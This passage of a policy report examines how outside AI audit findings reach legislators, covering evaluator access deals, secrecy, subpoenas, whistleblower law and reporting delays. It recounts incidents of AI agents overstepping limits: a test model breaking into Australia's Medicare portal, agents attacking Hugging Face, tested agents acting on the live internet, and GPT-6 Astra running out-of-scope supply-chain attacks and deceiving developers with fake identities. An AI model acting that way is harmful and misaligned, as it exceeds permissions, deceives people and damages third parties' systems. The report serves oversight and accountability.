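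Anthropic replied that the description did not fit all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

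The sources were anonymous, but the replies support part of their account. Anthropic acknowledged that it wanted the right to approve newcomers, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. OpenAI's denial does not rule out heavy redaction, and a company that can remove whatever it considers confidential may not need to approve the rest. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

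### The agreements since October

On 15 October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that they still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to METR's findings but cannot veto them, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the missing text.

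Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the top two tiers can publish without approval, though those in the middle tier get less access. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, need permission to publish. Anthropic had named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, but in October the two were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report.

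OpenAI followed on 16 November with four agreements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the announcements by OpenAI and Apollo Research at length. Apollo and Transluce are research organisations that test AI models, and Goodfire studies models' inner workings.

| Evaluator | Task | Access and length | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff with access close to an employee's; no end date reported | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
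| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | One narrow review; Anthropic may expand it | Anthropic must approve |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, simulated attacks and model behaviour | Unsettled in October | Unsettled in October |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and staff; six people for four months | Two reports, with redactions |
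| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward) | Records and versions of the model from that run; no length reported | Allowed after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Selected models, documents and staff; six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | No public results on models used only internally |
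| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems; no length reported | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR said it wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Its agreement with Anthropic comes fairly close to these terms. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*, Anthropic is encouraging employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

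Mother Jones reports that METR's October proposal also said outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure similar to what employees have. OpenAI conceded in a footnote that its agreement with METR was narrower than METR had proposed.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports OpenAI's response that no standards for embedded assessment existed yet, that the company expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees it had not approved in advance.

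OpenAI's answer is reasonable for a first attempt, but the agreements do not provide what Altman promised. As thezvi notes, the four projects also do not check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, a gap that matters to legislators. The projects are closer to evaluations of models and tools than to an audit of the company.

Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. This could keep rumours out of the findings, but it could also exclude an employee's accurate account of pressure to skip a test, because such pressure may leave no documents. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A committee should treat such a statement as a reason to question OpenAI's staff directly.

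### Which limits secrecy justifies

Developers have real secrets to protect, and some details are dangerous to publish. The companies are competing for trillion-dollar valuations, and an evaluator who has seen their training methods may later work for a rival. Goyal and colleagues note that outsiders can copy some of a model's abilities with only ordinary access to it. OpenAI may therefore have limited quotations from its agents' reasoning for commercial reasons.

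These reasons justify leaving model architecture out of a report, delaying the details of a flaw until the company has fixed it, and letting the company check a draft for errors. Anthropic's right to approve SecureBio's reports is easier to defend than most such rights because the subject is chemical and biological weapons, but a right to redact dangerous passages would probably be enough.

A developer's need for secrecy does not justify control over evaluators' conclusions, because a rival learns very little of use from a statement that a company broke its own safety policy. It also does not justify stopping evaluators from disclosing that a report has been redacted, or keeping the terms of their access confidential. Legislators need to know both to judge how far they can trust a report.

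Having an employee watch the evaluators may prevent theft, but other employees will speak less freely with a colleague in the room. Company-issued devices that never leave the premises, which OpenAI used in its summer pilot, protect documents without intruding on interviews. A ban on working for two developers at once is reasonable for an individual but would be excessive for a whole organisation. METR has agreements with both companies, which suggests that neither needs to impose such a ban on organisations.

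Developers also reasonably argue that auditors do not always need deep access. Goyal and colleagues simulated three kinds of audit, varying how far the auditor could see into a model, how many questions it could ask and how much computing power it had. More questions and computing power helped the auditor measure bias between groups more than seeing the model's inner workings did. But seeing the inner workings was decisive when a dishonest developer passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. It also helped, to a limited extent, to detect lies by language models. The bias and dishonesty tests used small models, and the study did not cover access to documents or interviews. Still, the results suggest that companies have the weakest case for limiting access when the auditor is looking for deception.

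Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, points out that outsiders get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about intellectual property. However, the law usually requires companies in those industries to allow this access. Anthropic has compared its agreement with METR to having government examiners permanently stationed in large banks, though a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave.

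### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, this voluntary agreement covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Reuters reports that the accord is one page long and does not specify how the independent reviews should work. Trump has called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

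A developer could apparently meet the commitment with almost any of the contracts described above, including one that requires its approval for every report. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said its November agreements support its commitments under the accord.

The board committee has much the same strengths and limits as internal audit. Its records could help a later investigation, but its members have no duty to inform anyone in government.

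The companies made their promises to the president, and his Super Intelligence Force has set a deadline of 31 December for hiring auditors. Congress did not sign the accord, and Reuters' account mentions no role for it. A congressional committee that wants to see the auditors' reports will have to use its own powers.

### Subpoenas and closed hearings

A private confidentiality agreement does not excuse a witness from obeying a congressional subpoena. One of OpenAI's contract excerpts allows for this by permitting disclosures "required by law or court order". The evaluator must make diligent efforts to limit what it discloses, seek confidential treatment and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. These terms suit a court better than a congressional committee, which does not have to give OpenAI a role in its hearing. Even so, the company would probably get time to object.

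An invitation to testify probably would not count as a legal requirement. Committees sometimes get around this by issuing a "friendly" subpoena to a willing witness who needs legal cover. An evaluator with a serious finding could tell a committee, without revealing the finding, that it would obey a subpoena, though even that might breach a strict contract.

METR has been open about its restrictions and has revealed that OpenAI holds a 61-page report on its monitoring system and a private report on the Hugging Face incident, which would help a committee decide what to demand. But the committee would have to get the full transcripts of the Hugging Face agents from OpenAI, because evaluators were not allowed to keep them and so could not produce them under subpoena.

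If a witness refuses to comply with a subpoena, a chamber can refer the case for prosecution or sue to enforce it. The Justice Department may decline to prosecute, and a lawsuit can take months or longer. The majority party also largely controls subpoenas.

A committee can address the objection that testimony would expose secrets by closing the hearing. Senate rules allow this to protect national security and, in some circumstances, trade secrets. Closing the hearing does not release an evaluator from a contract, so the committee may still need a subpoena. For the reasons given earlier, the committee should avoid hearing everything in secret. It could take the technical details in private and then ask the witness in public whether the company had broken its own rules.

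Legislators can also get information through lawsuits. In November California's attorney general sued OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The state can seek internal documents for the case, and legislators will be able to read whatever enters the public record, though a judge may seal some documents.

Parliamentary privilege protects witnesses more strongly in Britain and Australia, where they generally cannot be sued over evidence they give to a committee. Committees there can also demand documents. In 2018 a House of Commons committee ordered a visiting American software executive to hand over internal Facebook papers that a California court had sealed, and then published many of them. It could do this only because he was in London. A British committee could not force a researcher in San Francisco to appear.

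### Whistleblower protection for an auditor's staff

Whistleblower law may give little help to an auditor's employee who cannot wait for a subpoena, because much of it protects people from their own employer. California's SB 53 protects a frontier developer's employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The law does not extend this protection to an outside auditor's staff, and it does not list the state Legislature among the recipients.

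Financial law offers more protection through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers people who report certain kinds of fraud to regulators or members of Congress. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act protects employees of a listed company's private contractors as well as the company's own. The Act could therefore protect an AI auditor's employee who reported that a listed developer had misled investors about safety, but not one who reported a danger that involved no fraud.

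As introduced in the Senate in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect an AI developer's employees and independent contractors who report AI dangers or violations to Congress. METR's staff are not OpenAI employees and may not be OpenAI contractors either, especially when METR works without payment. Congress could remove the doubt by extending the bill to the staff of any outside evaluator.

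The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also gives auditors' staff some protection. It shields any individual from liability under trade secret law for telling a government official in confidence about a suspected violation of law. But a developer that broke its own voluntary safety policy might not have violated any law, and it could still try to sue for breach of contract. Legislators are also less certain than regulators to count as government officials under the Act.

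The European Union's whistleblower directive expressly covers people who work under contractors and suppliers, and since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. But it generally directs reports to the company or the authorities, not to parliaments.

None of these laws clearly prevents a developer from declining to invite an auditor back, which is the most likely form of retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter from evaluators asking for protection from retaliation, along with broad access and control over findings. The developer's own employees may be more exposed to retaliation. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in the autumn, including Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately in an outside safety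 collaboration. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, their former colleagues now have a reason to tell auditors less.

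## How long findings take and why they arrive after deployment

An auditor who is free to report still needs time to get access, run tests and write up the results. The company, officials and legislators then add further delays, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime. The research institute Epoch AI ranks models on an index of overall capabilities, and the median leader has held first place for only about seven weeks.

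### Where the time goes

Unless a law requires otherwise, the developer decides when an outsider gets access. Negotiating a contract can take weeks, and the tester may also have to make its own systems safe. In July 2026, some agents UK AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI then tightened the security of its evaluations, and in October it reported that work still remained.

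The tester chooses the methods, but before a release the developer usually decides how long testing can last. Running a test often takes less time than building it. UK AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network for hacking tests, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, typically in about 15 hours. A tester that starts building a test when a new model arrives will probably finish after the release, but a test built earlier may be too easy by the time the model arrives.

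The tester also controls the writing. It spends much of the writing time reading what AI agents did during the tests, checking the conclusions and deciding which details are too dangerous to publish.

The developer then reviews the draft. GAO allows up to 30 days for this, but a private contract may set no limit.

Whoever holds the finished report controls its release. According to TRT Haber's Turkish report *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, UK AISI published its Zero Energy findings on Tuesday 1 December, but the prime minister had them before his Monday speech about keeping AI under human control. This short head start probably did little harm, but ministers could have kept the findings to themselves for much longer.

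The last delay comes from the legislature's calendar, which depends on committee chairs, party majorities, recesses and elections. Senator Hassan's hearing on AI risks, for example, has to wait for the new Congress in January.

### The arithmetic of periodic audits

Auditing at regular intervals adds another delay, because a company can change something long before the next audit. Suppose audits are P weeks apart and each report takes L weeks to reach its readers. If a change is made at a random time, the next audit comes between zero and P weeks later, or P/2 weeks on average. The report then reaches readers an average of P/2 + L weeks after the change, and at most P + L weeks after it.

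The table uses two values of L. The first, four weeks, is roughly the 30 days that Illinois and the FRONTIER Act give a developer to publish, with no time included for the auditor to write the report. The second, thirteen weeks, adds about two months for writing.

| Time between audits (P) | Time for the report (L) | Average wait | Longest wait | Average wait compared with seven weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
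| One year (52 weeks) | 4 weeks | 30 weeks | 56 weeks | 4.3 times as long |
| One year (52 weeks) | 13 weeks | 39 weeks | 65 weeks | 5.6 times as long |
| Six months (26 weeks) | 4 weeks | 17 weeks | 30 weeks | 2.4 times as long |
| Six months (26 weeks) | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 39 weeks | 3.7 times as long |

Even with six-monthly audits and quick reports, findings take, on average, more than twice as long to arrive as the median model stays in the lead. To bring the average down to seven weeks with a four-week report, auditors would have to examine the company every six weeks. With a 13-week report, they could not reach that average however often they audited. Cutting one week from the report saves as much time, on average, as cutting two weeks from the interval between audits, and it probably costs much less.

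Epoch's figure measures how long a model keeps the lead, which it loses when any company releases a better one. Customers may go on using the old model for months. A finding that takes 17 weeks will therefore usually concern a model that is no longer the most capable, though many people may still depend on it.

The average also depends on changes happening at random times. A developer that knows when the auditor is coming could loosen a safeguard just after the visit, and the finding would take close to the maximum time. Reports triggered by an event, like the FRONTIER Act's supplemental reports, avoid this problem because the auditor doesn't wait for the next scheduled audit.

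The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires very large search engines and online platforms, including social media, to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission named the first 19 services in April 2023, and their duties began in late August. Auditors had until late August 2024 to finish the first reports. The companies had to send the reports to the Commission and a national regulator without undue delay, but they had up to three months to publish them. The first public versions appeared around the end of November 2024.

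A fault that existed on the first day of the audited year could therefore have taken 15 months to become public (the 65 weeks in the table). The Act does not require anyone to send the reports to the European Parliament, so its members normally had to wait for the public versions, from which companies could remove confidential information. The delay matters less for these audits than it would for tests of an AI model, because the audits mostly examine procedures, such as how a platform assesses risks or handles complaints.

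### Ten dated cases

The table below shows how long after an event, usually a release or a breach, someone outside the developer could read about it. The Digital Services Act reports are the only audits in the table that were required by law.

| Case | Type | Starting point | When others found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large online platforms in the EU | Audits required by law | Duties began in late August 2023 | First public reports in late November 2024 | About 15 months |
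| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Disclosure by the developer | Released 25 March 2025 | First safety document on 16 April; parliamentarians complained on 29 August | 22 days; 157 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | Government evaluation | Released in late April 2026 | UK AISI's report on 30 April | About a week |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Government evaluation | Released 16 June 2026 | CAISI's report on 8 July | 22 days |
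| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal | Disclosure by the developer | Breach on 19 June 2026, Australian time | Government emailed on 10 September; hearing on 6 October | 83 days; 109 days |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | Investigation by agreement | Mid-July 2026 | Outside researchers' report on 26 August | About six weeks |
| Agents under test at UK AISI | Disclosure by the tester | Detected 28 July 2026 | UK AISI's report in early August | About a week |
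| GPT-6 Astra's supply-chain attacks | Government evaluation | Rollout began 3 September 2026 | UK AISI's report on 28 September | 25 days |
| GPT-6 Astra and Zero Energy | Government evaluation | Rollout began 3 September 2026 | UK AISI's report on 1 December | 89 days |
| Four chatbots tested by GAO | Covert government evaluation | Tests in spring 2026 | Public report on 18 November | Roughly six to eight months |

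The quickest reports came from government testers who examined one model for a few kinds of danger. The GPT-5.5 report, whose date is given by Digital Today, mainly concerned the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered safeguards and security as well as capabilities and still appeared within about three weeks. But Z.ai, a Chinese company, had published the model's weights on the first day, so by then nobody could recall every copy.

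UK AISI also reported its own mistake quickly. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July, and UK AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. In 10 of 122 attempts at a hacking exercise, agents had acted without permission on the live internet. UK AISI published an account about a week later, and on 23 October it published a fuller analysis of why one of the models had misbehaved. This suggests that an organisation can describe a serious incident before fully understanding it.

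These cases leave out unpublished findings, so they probably make the system look faster than it is.

### UK AISI and GPT-6 Astra

Before GPT-6 Astra's release, UK AISI gave it a security test with limits on what it was allowed to attack, using simulations that could not affect real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that the model completed a supply-chain attack on software outside those limits in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that other people will later install. The model created fake identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

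Even after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet. It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this reply as approval even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

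The 29.2% figure measures what the model tended to do in a simulation, not how often customers would see it happen. The model may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of the simulation, and UK AISI had switched off the filters that OpenAI uses to block such attacks.

OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, and UK AISI published its report 25 days later. The main result was probably public sooner, because *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a post by the software security company Socket, indicates that OpenAI described the result in the system card it published at release. A legislator could apparently have read the developer's version that day, in a very long technical document, but had to wait for the tester's own account. Both came too late for Parliament to question the finding before the release.

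The Zero Energy result took much longer, and UK AISI published it 89 days after the rollout began. GPT-6 Astra broke into the simulated network in every run it completed, with a median time of 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The institute had to build the test first, so it was not necessarily slow to write up its results. For much of those three months, possibly nobody outside OpenAI knew the model could break into such a network.

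The simulated network in this test had automated protection but no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than UK AISI had intended. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off again. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

### The Medicare breach

OpenAI discovered and disclosed the Australian breach itself. On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model was researching medical spending in an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and obtained public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model saw patients' records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor",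 according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

Most of the delay occurred inside the company. OpenAI found the breach while reviewing old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August, almost eight weeks after it happened. OpenAI then waited another four weeks to tell anyone in Australia. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. This is a reasonable motive, but the agency that ran the portal could have helped establish the facts, and it could not repair the weakness until OpenAI disclosed it. Kwon agreed that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

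More time then passed within the Australian government. Documents tabled in parliament, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), show that OpenAI emailed a public address for security tips at 2.42am on 10 September. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, first saw the message almost 36 hours later. After a weekend, the agency confirmed on 15 September that the weakness was real. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the weakness nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September and complained that the company had taken ["way too long"]() to inform the government.

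Parliament moved quickly once it knew about the breach. A joint committee already holding an inquiry into AI questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October, 12 days after Albanese's announcement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that Kwon began with an apology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to appear. The committee also heard evidence about copyright that week, so it probably had not arranged the hearings just for this breach. A legislature without an open inquiry would have needed more time.

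The committee did not have the government's emails when it questioned Kwon. The minister for government services released them on 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman. Until then, members could easily criticise OpenAI's four weeks of silence but knew much less about the nine days for which officials were responsible.

The hearing came too late to prevent or limit any harm, but it could still inform legislation. The government plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027 and is considering whether to make companies report AI-related security incidents. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would welcome such a rule.

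### The late safety documents for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians complained about Google's delay in publishing its own safety information for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google had signed international commitments to be open about how it tests its most capable models for severe risks. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but published no safety document until 16 April, 22 days later. That document was only six pages long, and a more detailed version followed on 28 April.

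Google had called the March release experimental and said it would publish the document when it made the model generally available. The label matters little for safety, because the public could already use the model. Google may have run its safety tests on time, but outsiders could not check this for three weeks because they had no results to read.

In an open letter dated 29 August, more than five months after the release, the parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, organised the letter. The signatories wrote as individuals, not as a committee, so Google had no duty to answer their questions in a hearing.

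On the day of the release, any reader could have confirmed that the document was missing, without special access or technical skill. The remaining delay was the time it took for someone to notice, gather signatures and get legislators' attention, which faster audits would not have shortened.

### Why an audit before release can still be too late

The Medicare breach happened during an internal test of an unreleased model, and the attack on Hugging Face also began inside OpenAI. Even if auditors had approved those models the day before release, their reports would have come after the damage.

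Developers also use unreleased models for their own work. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) raises particular concern about models that do privileged tasks, such as AI research, preparing training data or maintaining a company's core systems. A model with hidden faults could corrupt safety research or the data used to train its successor. A thief who stole an unreleased model would get a powerful system the public did not know existed. In these cases the danger begins when employees start using the model, which may be months before anyone announces a release date.

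OpenAI has partly accepted this point, saying that a model as good at cyberattacks as Astra needs safeguards during development as well as before release. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes new tests that a model must pass before employees can use it, followed by a period of restricted use. OpenAI also says it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet the new rules, so some of that work must have started without these safeguards. OpenAI designed and ran the new checks itself, and legislators learned about them from the system card, which it published at release.

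Outsiders usually know much less about internal use than about public products. Charnock and colleagues point out that California's law and the EU's Code of Practice both require some reporting on internal use but do not specify exactly what companies must report. They suggest that developers could report the results of certain capability tests after each major internal update, or at least every 90 days. By the formula above, a 90-day cycle would give an average wait of 45 days, slightly less than Epoch's seven weeks, before counting the time to write and deliver the report. Because the results would come from the developer, someone else would still need to check them.

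Even if the danger begins only at release, testers may not have enough time to find it beforehand. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI promised that government agencies and selected safety organisations would test Astra. The rollout began on 3 September, so testers who started after the promise had less than four weeks before release. Some may have had earlier access, but OpenAI was still deciding in August how dangerous the model was.

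A short test can miss what a model would do with more time. Half of GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks on Zero Energy took longer than 42.6 hours, so a tester who stopped each run after a day would have recorded many of them as failures. UK AISI has found more generally that agents appear more capable when given more computing power, and it described its Zero Energy results as a minimum estimate of what the models could do. If a tester finds nothing in three weeks, a committee should ask how long each test ran and what the tester had no time to try.

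A developer can also change a model after the tests. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI replied that it had released the model with stricter protection against dangerous cyber requests. The change may well have made the model safer, but UK AISI's test could not measure by how much. SecureBio also tested pre-release versions of GPT-6 Astra, for biological risks.

Models and their published test results can change after release. In the system card, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. On 22 September it corrected some of Astra's health scores because it had set up the original tests wrongly. A week later, just one day after UK AISI published its supply-chain findings, OpenAI added a section on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. UK AISI's pre-release tests probably could not cover how the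 model would behave in a new product that runs continuously.

Testing before release is still useful because a tester can find faults while the developer is free to delay. But an audit that ends on release day cannot cover earlier internal use or later changes.

### Whether late findings are useless

A finding may still be useful after the model is public, because a report can help in ways other than changing the system it describes. Someone could argue that it is worthless by then because the harm is already possible, a newer model will soon replace the old one, and what the auditor learned will not apply to the replacement.

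People can still limit the harm when a finding arrives too late to prevent the release. After the Zero Energy results, the National Cyber Security Centre told British organisations to take old systems offline and to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. Organisations could follow that advice without any action by OpenAI. The advice would have been more useful in September, when Astra first became available, but most of the organisations that needed it had probably not yet been attacked when it came.

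A finding can also stay relevant after the model it covers is replaced, because other developers soon build similar ones. UK AISI found in 2026 that two recent models with published weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A finding that reaches legislators three months after a closed model's release may therefore still give them a month or more before anyone can download a comparable model. This estimate is rough at best, since UK AISI warned that the pattern might not hold for the latest jumps in capability.

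Findings about behaviour are the least likely to carry over to the next model. GPT-5.5 completed no supply-chain attacks in UK AISI's test, whereas GPT-6 Astra completed them in more than a quarter of runs. A committee that relied on the GPT-5.5 result would have badly underestimated the risk a few months later. Comparing several models gives a more durable finding, here that the problem was getting worse, but trends can go out of date too. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 UK AISI's estimate that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every eight months. By May 2026, UK AISI had found that it was doubling faster.

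A security finding can apply to several models, because a company often protects them with the same systems. Charnock and colleagues describe how a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. If a company did not repair such a weakness, it could also affect the next model. After the repair, the technical details are of little use to a legislator, who still has reason to ask how well the company tests its own defences, because it missed the weakness.

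Findings about governance and broken promises stay useful longest. If Google broke its commitment in March 2025, the release of a newer Gemini model did not change that, and legislators can take it into account when a company offers another voluntary promise. After the criticism in Australia, OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, so it would now be unfair to assume that OpenAI always waits a month. But a committee deciding whether to make reporting compulsory can still consider that, in the Medicare case, the company at first chose to wait when there was no rule.

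Bovens argued that a report can have an effect before anyone writes it. Charnock and colleagues cite a 2005 study by Vinten and colleagues, which found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit. The Gujarat experiment offers stronger evidence, because plants polluted less once their auditors had reason to tell the truth. But those plants faced a regulator that could punish them and a pollution limit that inspectors could check them against, while a frontier developer with a vague safety policy faces neither.

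The evidence from AI developers is weaker. OpenAI's quick report to New South Wales came after the prime minister had publicly criticised the company and shortly before Kwon had to face the committee, so both past and expected scrutiny may have contributed to its speed. Kwon gave a more technical reason, saying the company now monitored training in real time and could spot a breach sooner. Better monitoring would explain why OpenAI discovered the second breach quickly, but not why it told the government without waiting to establish all the facts. On that point, Kwon said the company had changed its policy because of what it learned from the first breach.

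Expecting an audit can also lead to improvements that do not last. Employees who tidy their records for a yearly audit may go back to their old habits the following week, and auditors might not discover this until the next audit. Unannounced checks make it harder to lapse unnoticed, though a developer that admits auditors voluntarily may not agree to them.

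## Rules that would bring findings to legislators sooner

Developers and government departments could often get findings to legislators sooner by passing them on, but few rules require this for AI. In other fields, American law already requires officials or auditors to report serious problems within days. Four existing procedures show what a rule for AI auditors could look like and where it might fail.

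### The inspectors general's seven-day letter

Most large US federal agencies have an inspector general, who audits the agency from within and reports to both its head and Congress. Title 5 of the US Code requires inspectors general to tell the agency head immediately about "particularly serious or flagrant problems" in its programmes. The head must then send the report, with any comments, to the relevant congressional committees within seven calendar days.

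In October 2019, for example, the acting inspector general of the Environmental Protection Agency wrote such a letter because the agency's chief of staff had refused to cooperate with investigators. The agency's head disagreed with the letter but sent it to Congress the following week with his lawyers' objections. The procedure is fast because the agency's head has almost nothing to decide.

The letter does not set a date for fixing the problem. Another provision of the U.S. Code gives agency heads six months to decide what to do about audit findings, and 12 months from an inspector general's report to finish acting on its recommendations.

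An inspector general examines a government agency, not the companies that the agency deals with. The Commerce Department's inspector general could already write a seven-day letter if officials at the department's AI testing centre suppressed a finding, but could not write one about a developer's safety practices. To cover those practices, a law would have to give an AI regulator the agency head's role and require it to pass an auditor's report to legislators within seven days. That would close the gap the FRONTIER Act leaves when the regulator dismisses a warning.

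Under a related rule, an inspector general who reports that an agency has refused to provide information must notify congressional committees if the agency still hasn't provided it 30 days later, according to notes to the Code copied by CustomsMobile. A similar rule would be useful for AI audits, because a committee needs no technical knowledge to ask why a company has denied its auditor access.

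AI auditors would also need protection from dismissal, because a developer can usually drop an auditor more easily than a president can remove an inspector general. The president must first give Congress 30 days' notice and reasons, but in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving that notice.

### The "urgent concern" procedure

Staff and contractors of US intelligence agencies have a separate way to get secret information to Congress. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, they take an "urgent concern" to the intelligence community's inspector general, who has 14 calendar days to judge whether it appears credible. PolicyRisk explains in a summary that the 14 days now start when the employee confirms that they intend to go to Congress. The inspector general sends a credible complaint to the Director, who then has a week to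 give it to Congress, as Straight Arrow News reports in *Secret complaint and disputed timeline drive concerns about DNI Tulsi Gabbard*, but nobody has a duty to act on it after that.

In 2019 the procedure failed at the last step. A whistleblower complained on 12 August that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The inspector general found the complaint credible and sent it on 26 August to the acting Director, Joseph Maguire, which gave him until 2 September to forward it to the intelligence committees. Maguire asked for legal advice instead. The Justice Department (2019) concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the alleged conduct did not relate to an intelligence activity under the Director's authority, so Maguire did not have to forward it.

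The Ukraine whistleblower's complaint came out because the inspector general told the House Intelligence Committee that the administration was blocking it, according to Talking Points Memo's *Inspectors General Bash DOJ Handling Of Ukraine Whistleblower’s Complaint*. The committee received it on 25 September, 23 days late. In an October letter, the inspectors general's council, CIGIE (2019), protested that the Justice Department had "effectively overruled" the inspector general. The council warned that the department's opinion could seriously undermine whistleblowers across the government (Euronews, 2019).

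A more recent complaint, about Tulsi Gabbard, then the Director of National Intelligence, took much longer. It was filed in May 2025 but reached congressional leaders only on 2 February 2026, according to a letter from Sen. Warner's office (2026). Gabbard said her acting general counsel had never told her about a request for guidance on how to send it. The whistleblower's lawyers disputed that explanation.

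In both cases the complaint had to pass through someone with an interest in it, either the Director or an official who served the president. The law for individual agencies, which congress.wiki reproduces, lets an agency head with a conflict of interest return the complaint so that the Director of National Intelligence handles it, but the agency head decides whether a conflict exists.

An AI version of this procedure would have to cover auditors and their staff, since the current one covers only people who work for the intelligence agencies. It would also need triggers that leave little room for legal interpretation, such as the theft of a model's weights or the release of a model that exceeds the developer's own danger limit. If the regulator missed the deadline, the auditor should be free to go directly to the committee.

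The U.S. Code's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* lets the Director of National Intelligence stop an investigation by the Inspector General to protect vital national security interests, but the Director must explain why to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days. A similar rule could require an AI regulator that dismisses an auditor's warning to explain its decision to legislators within seven days.

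### Section 10A and the company's own chance to report

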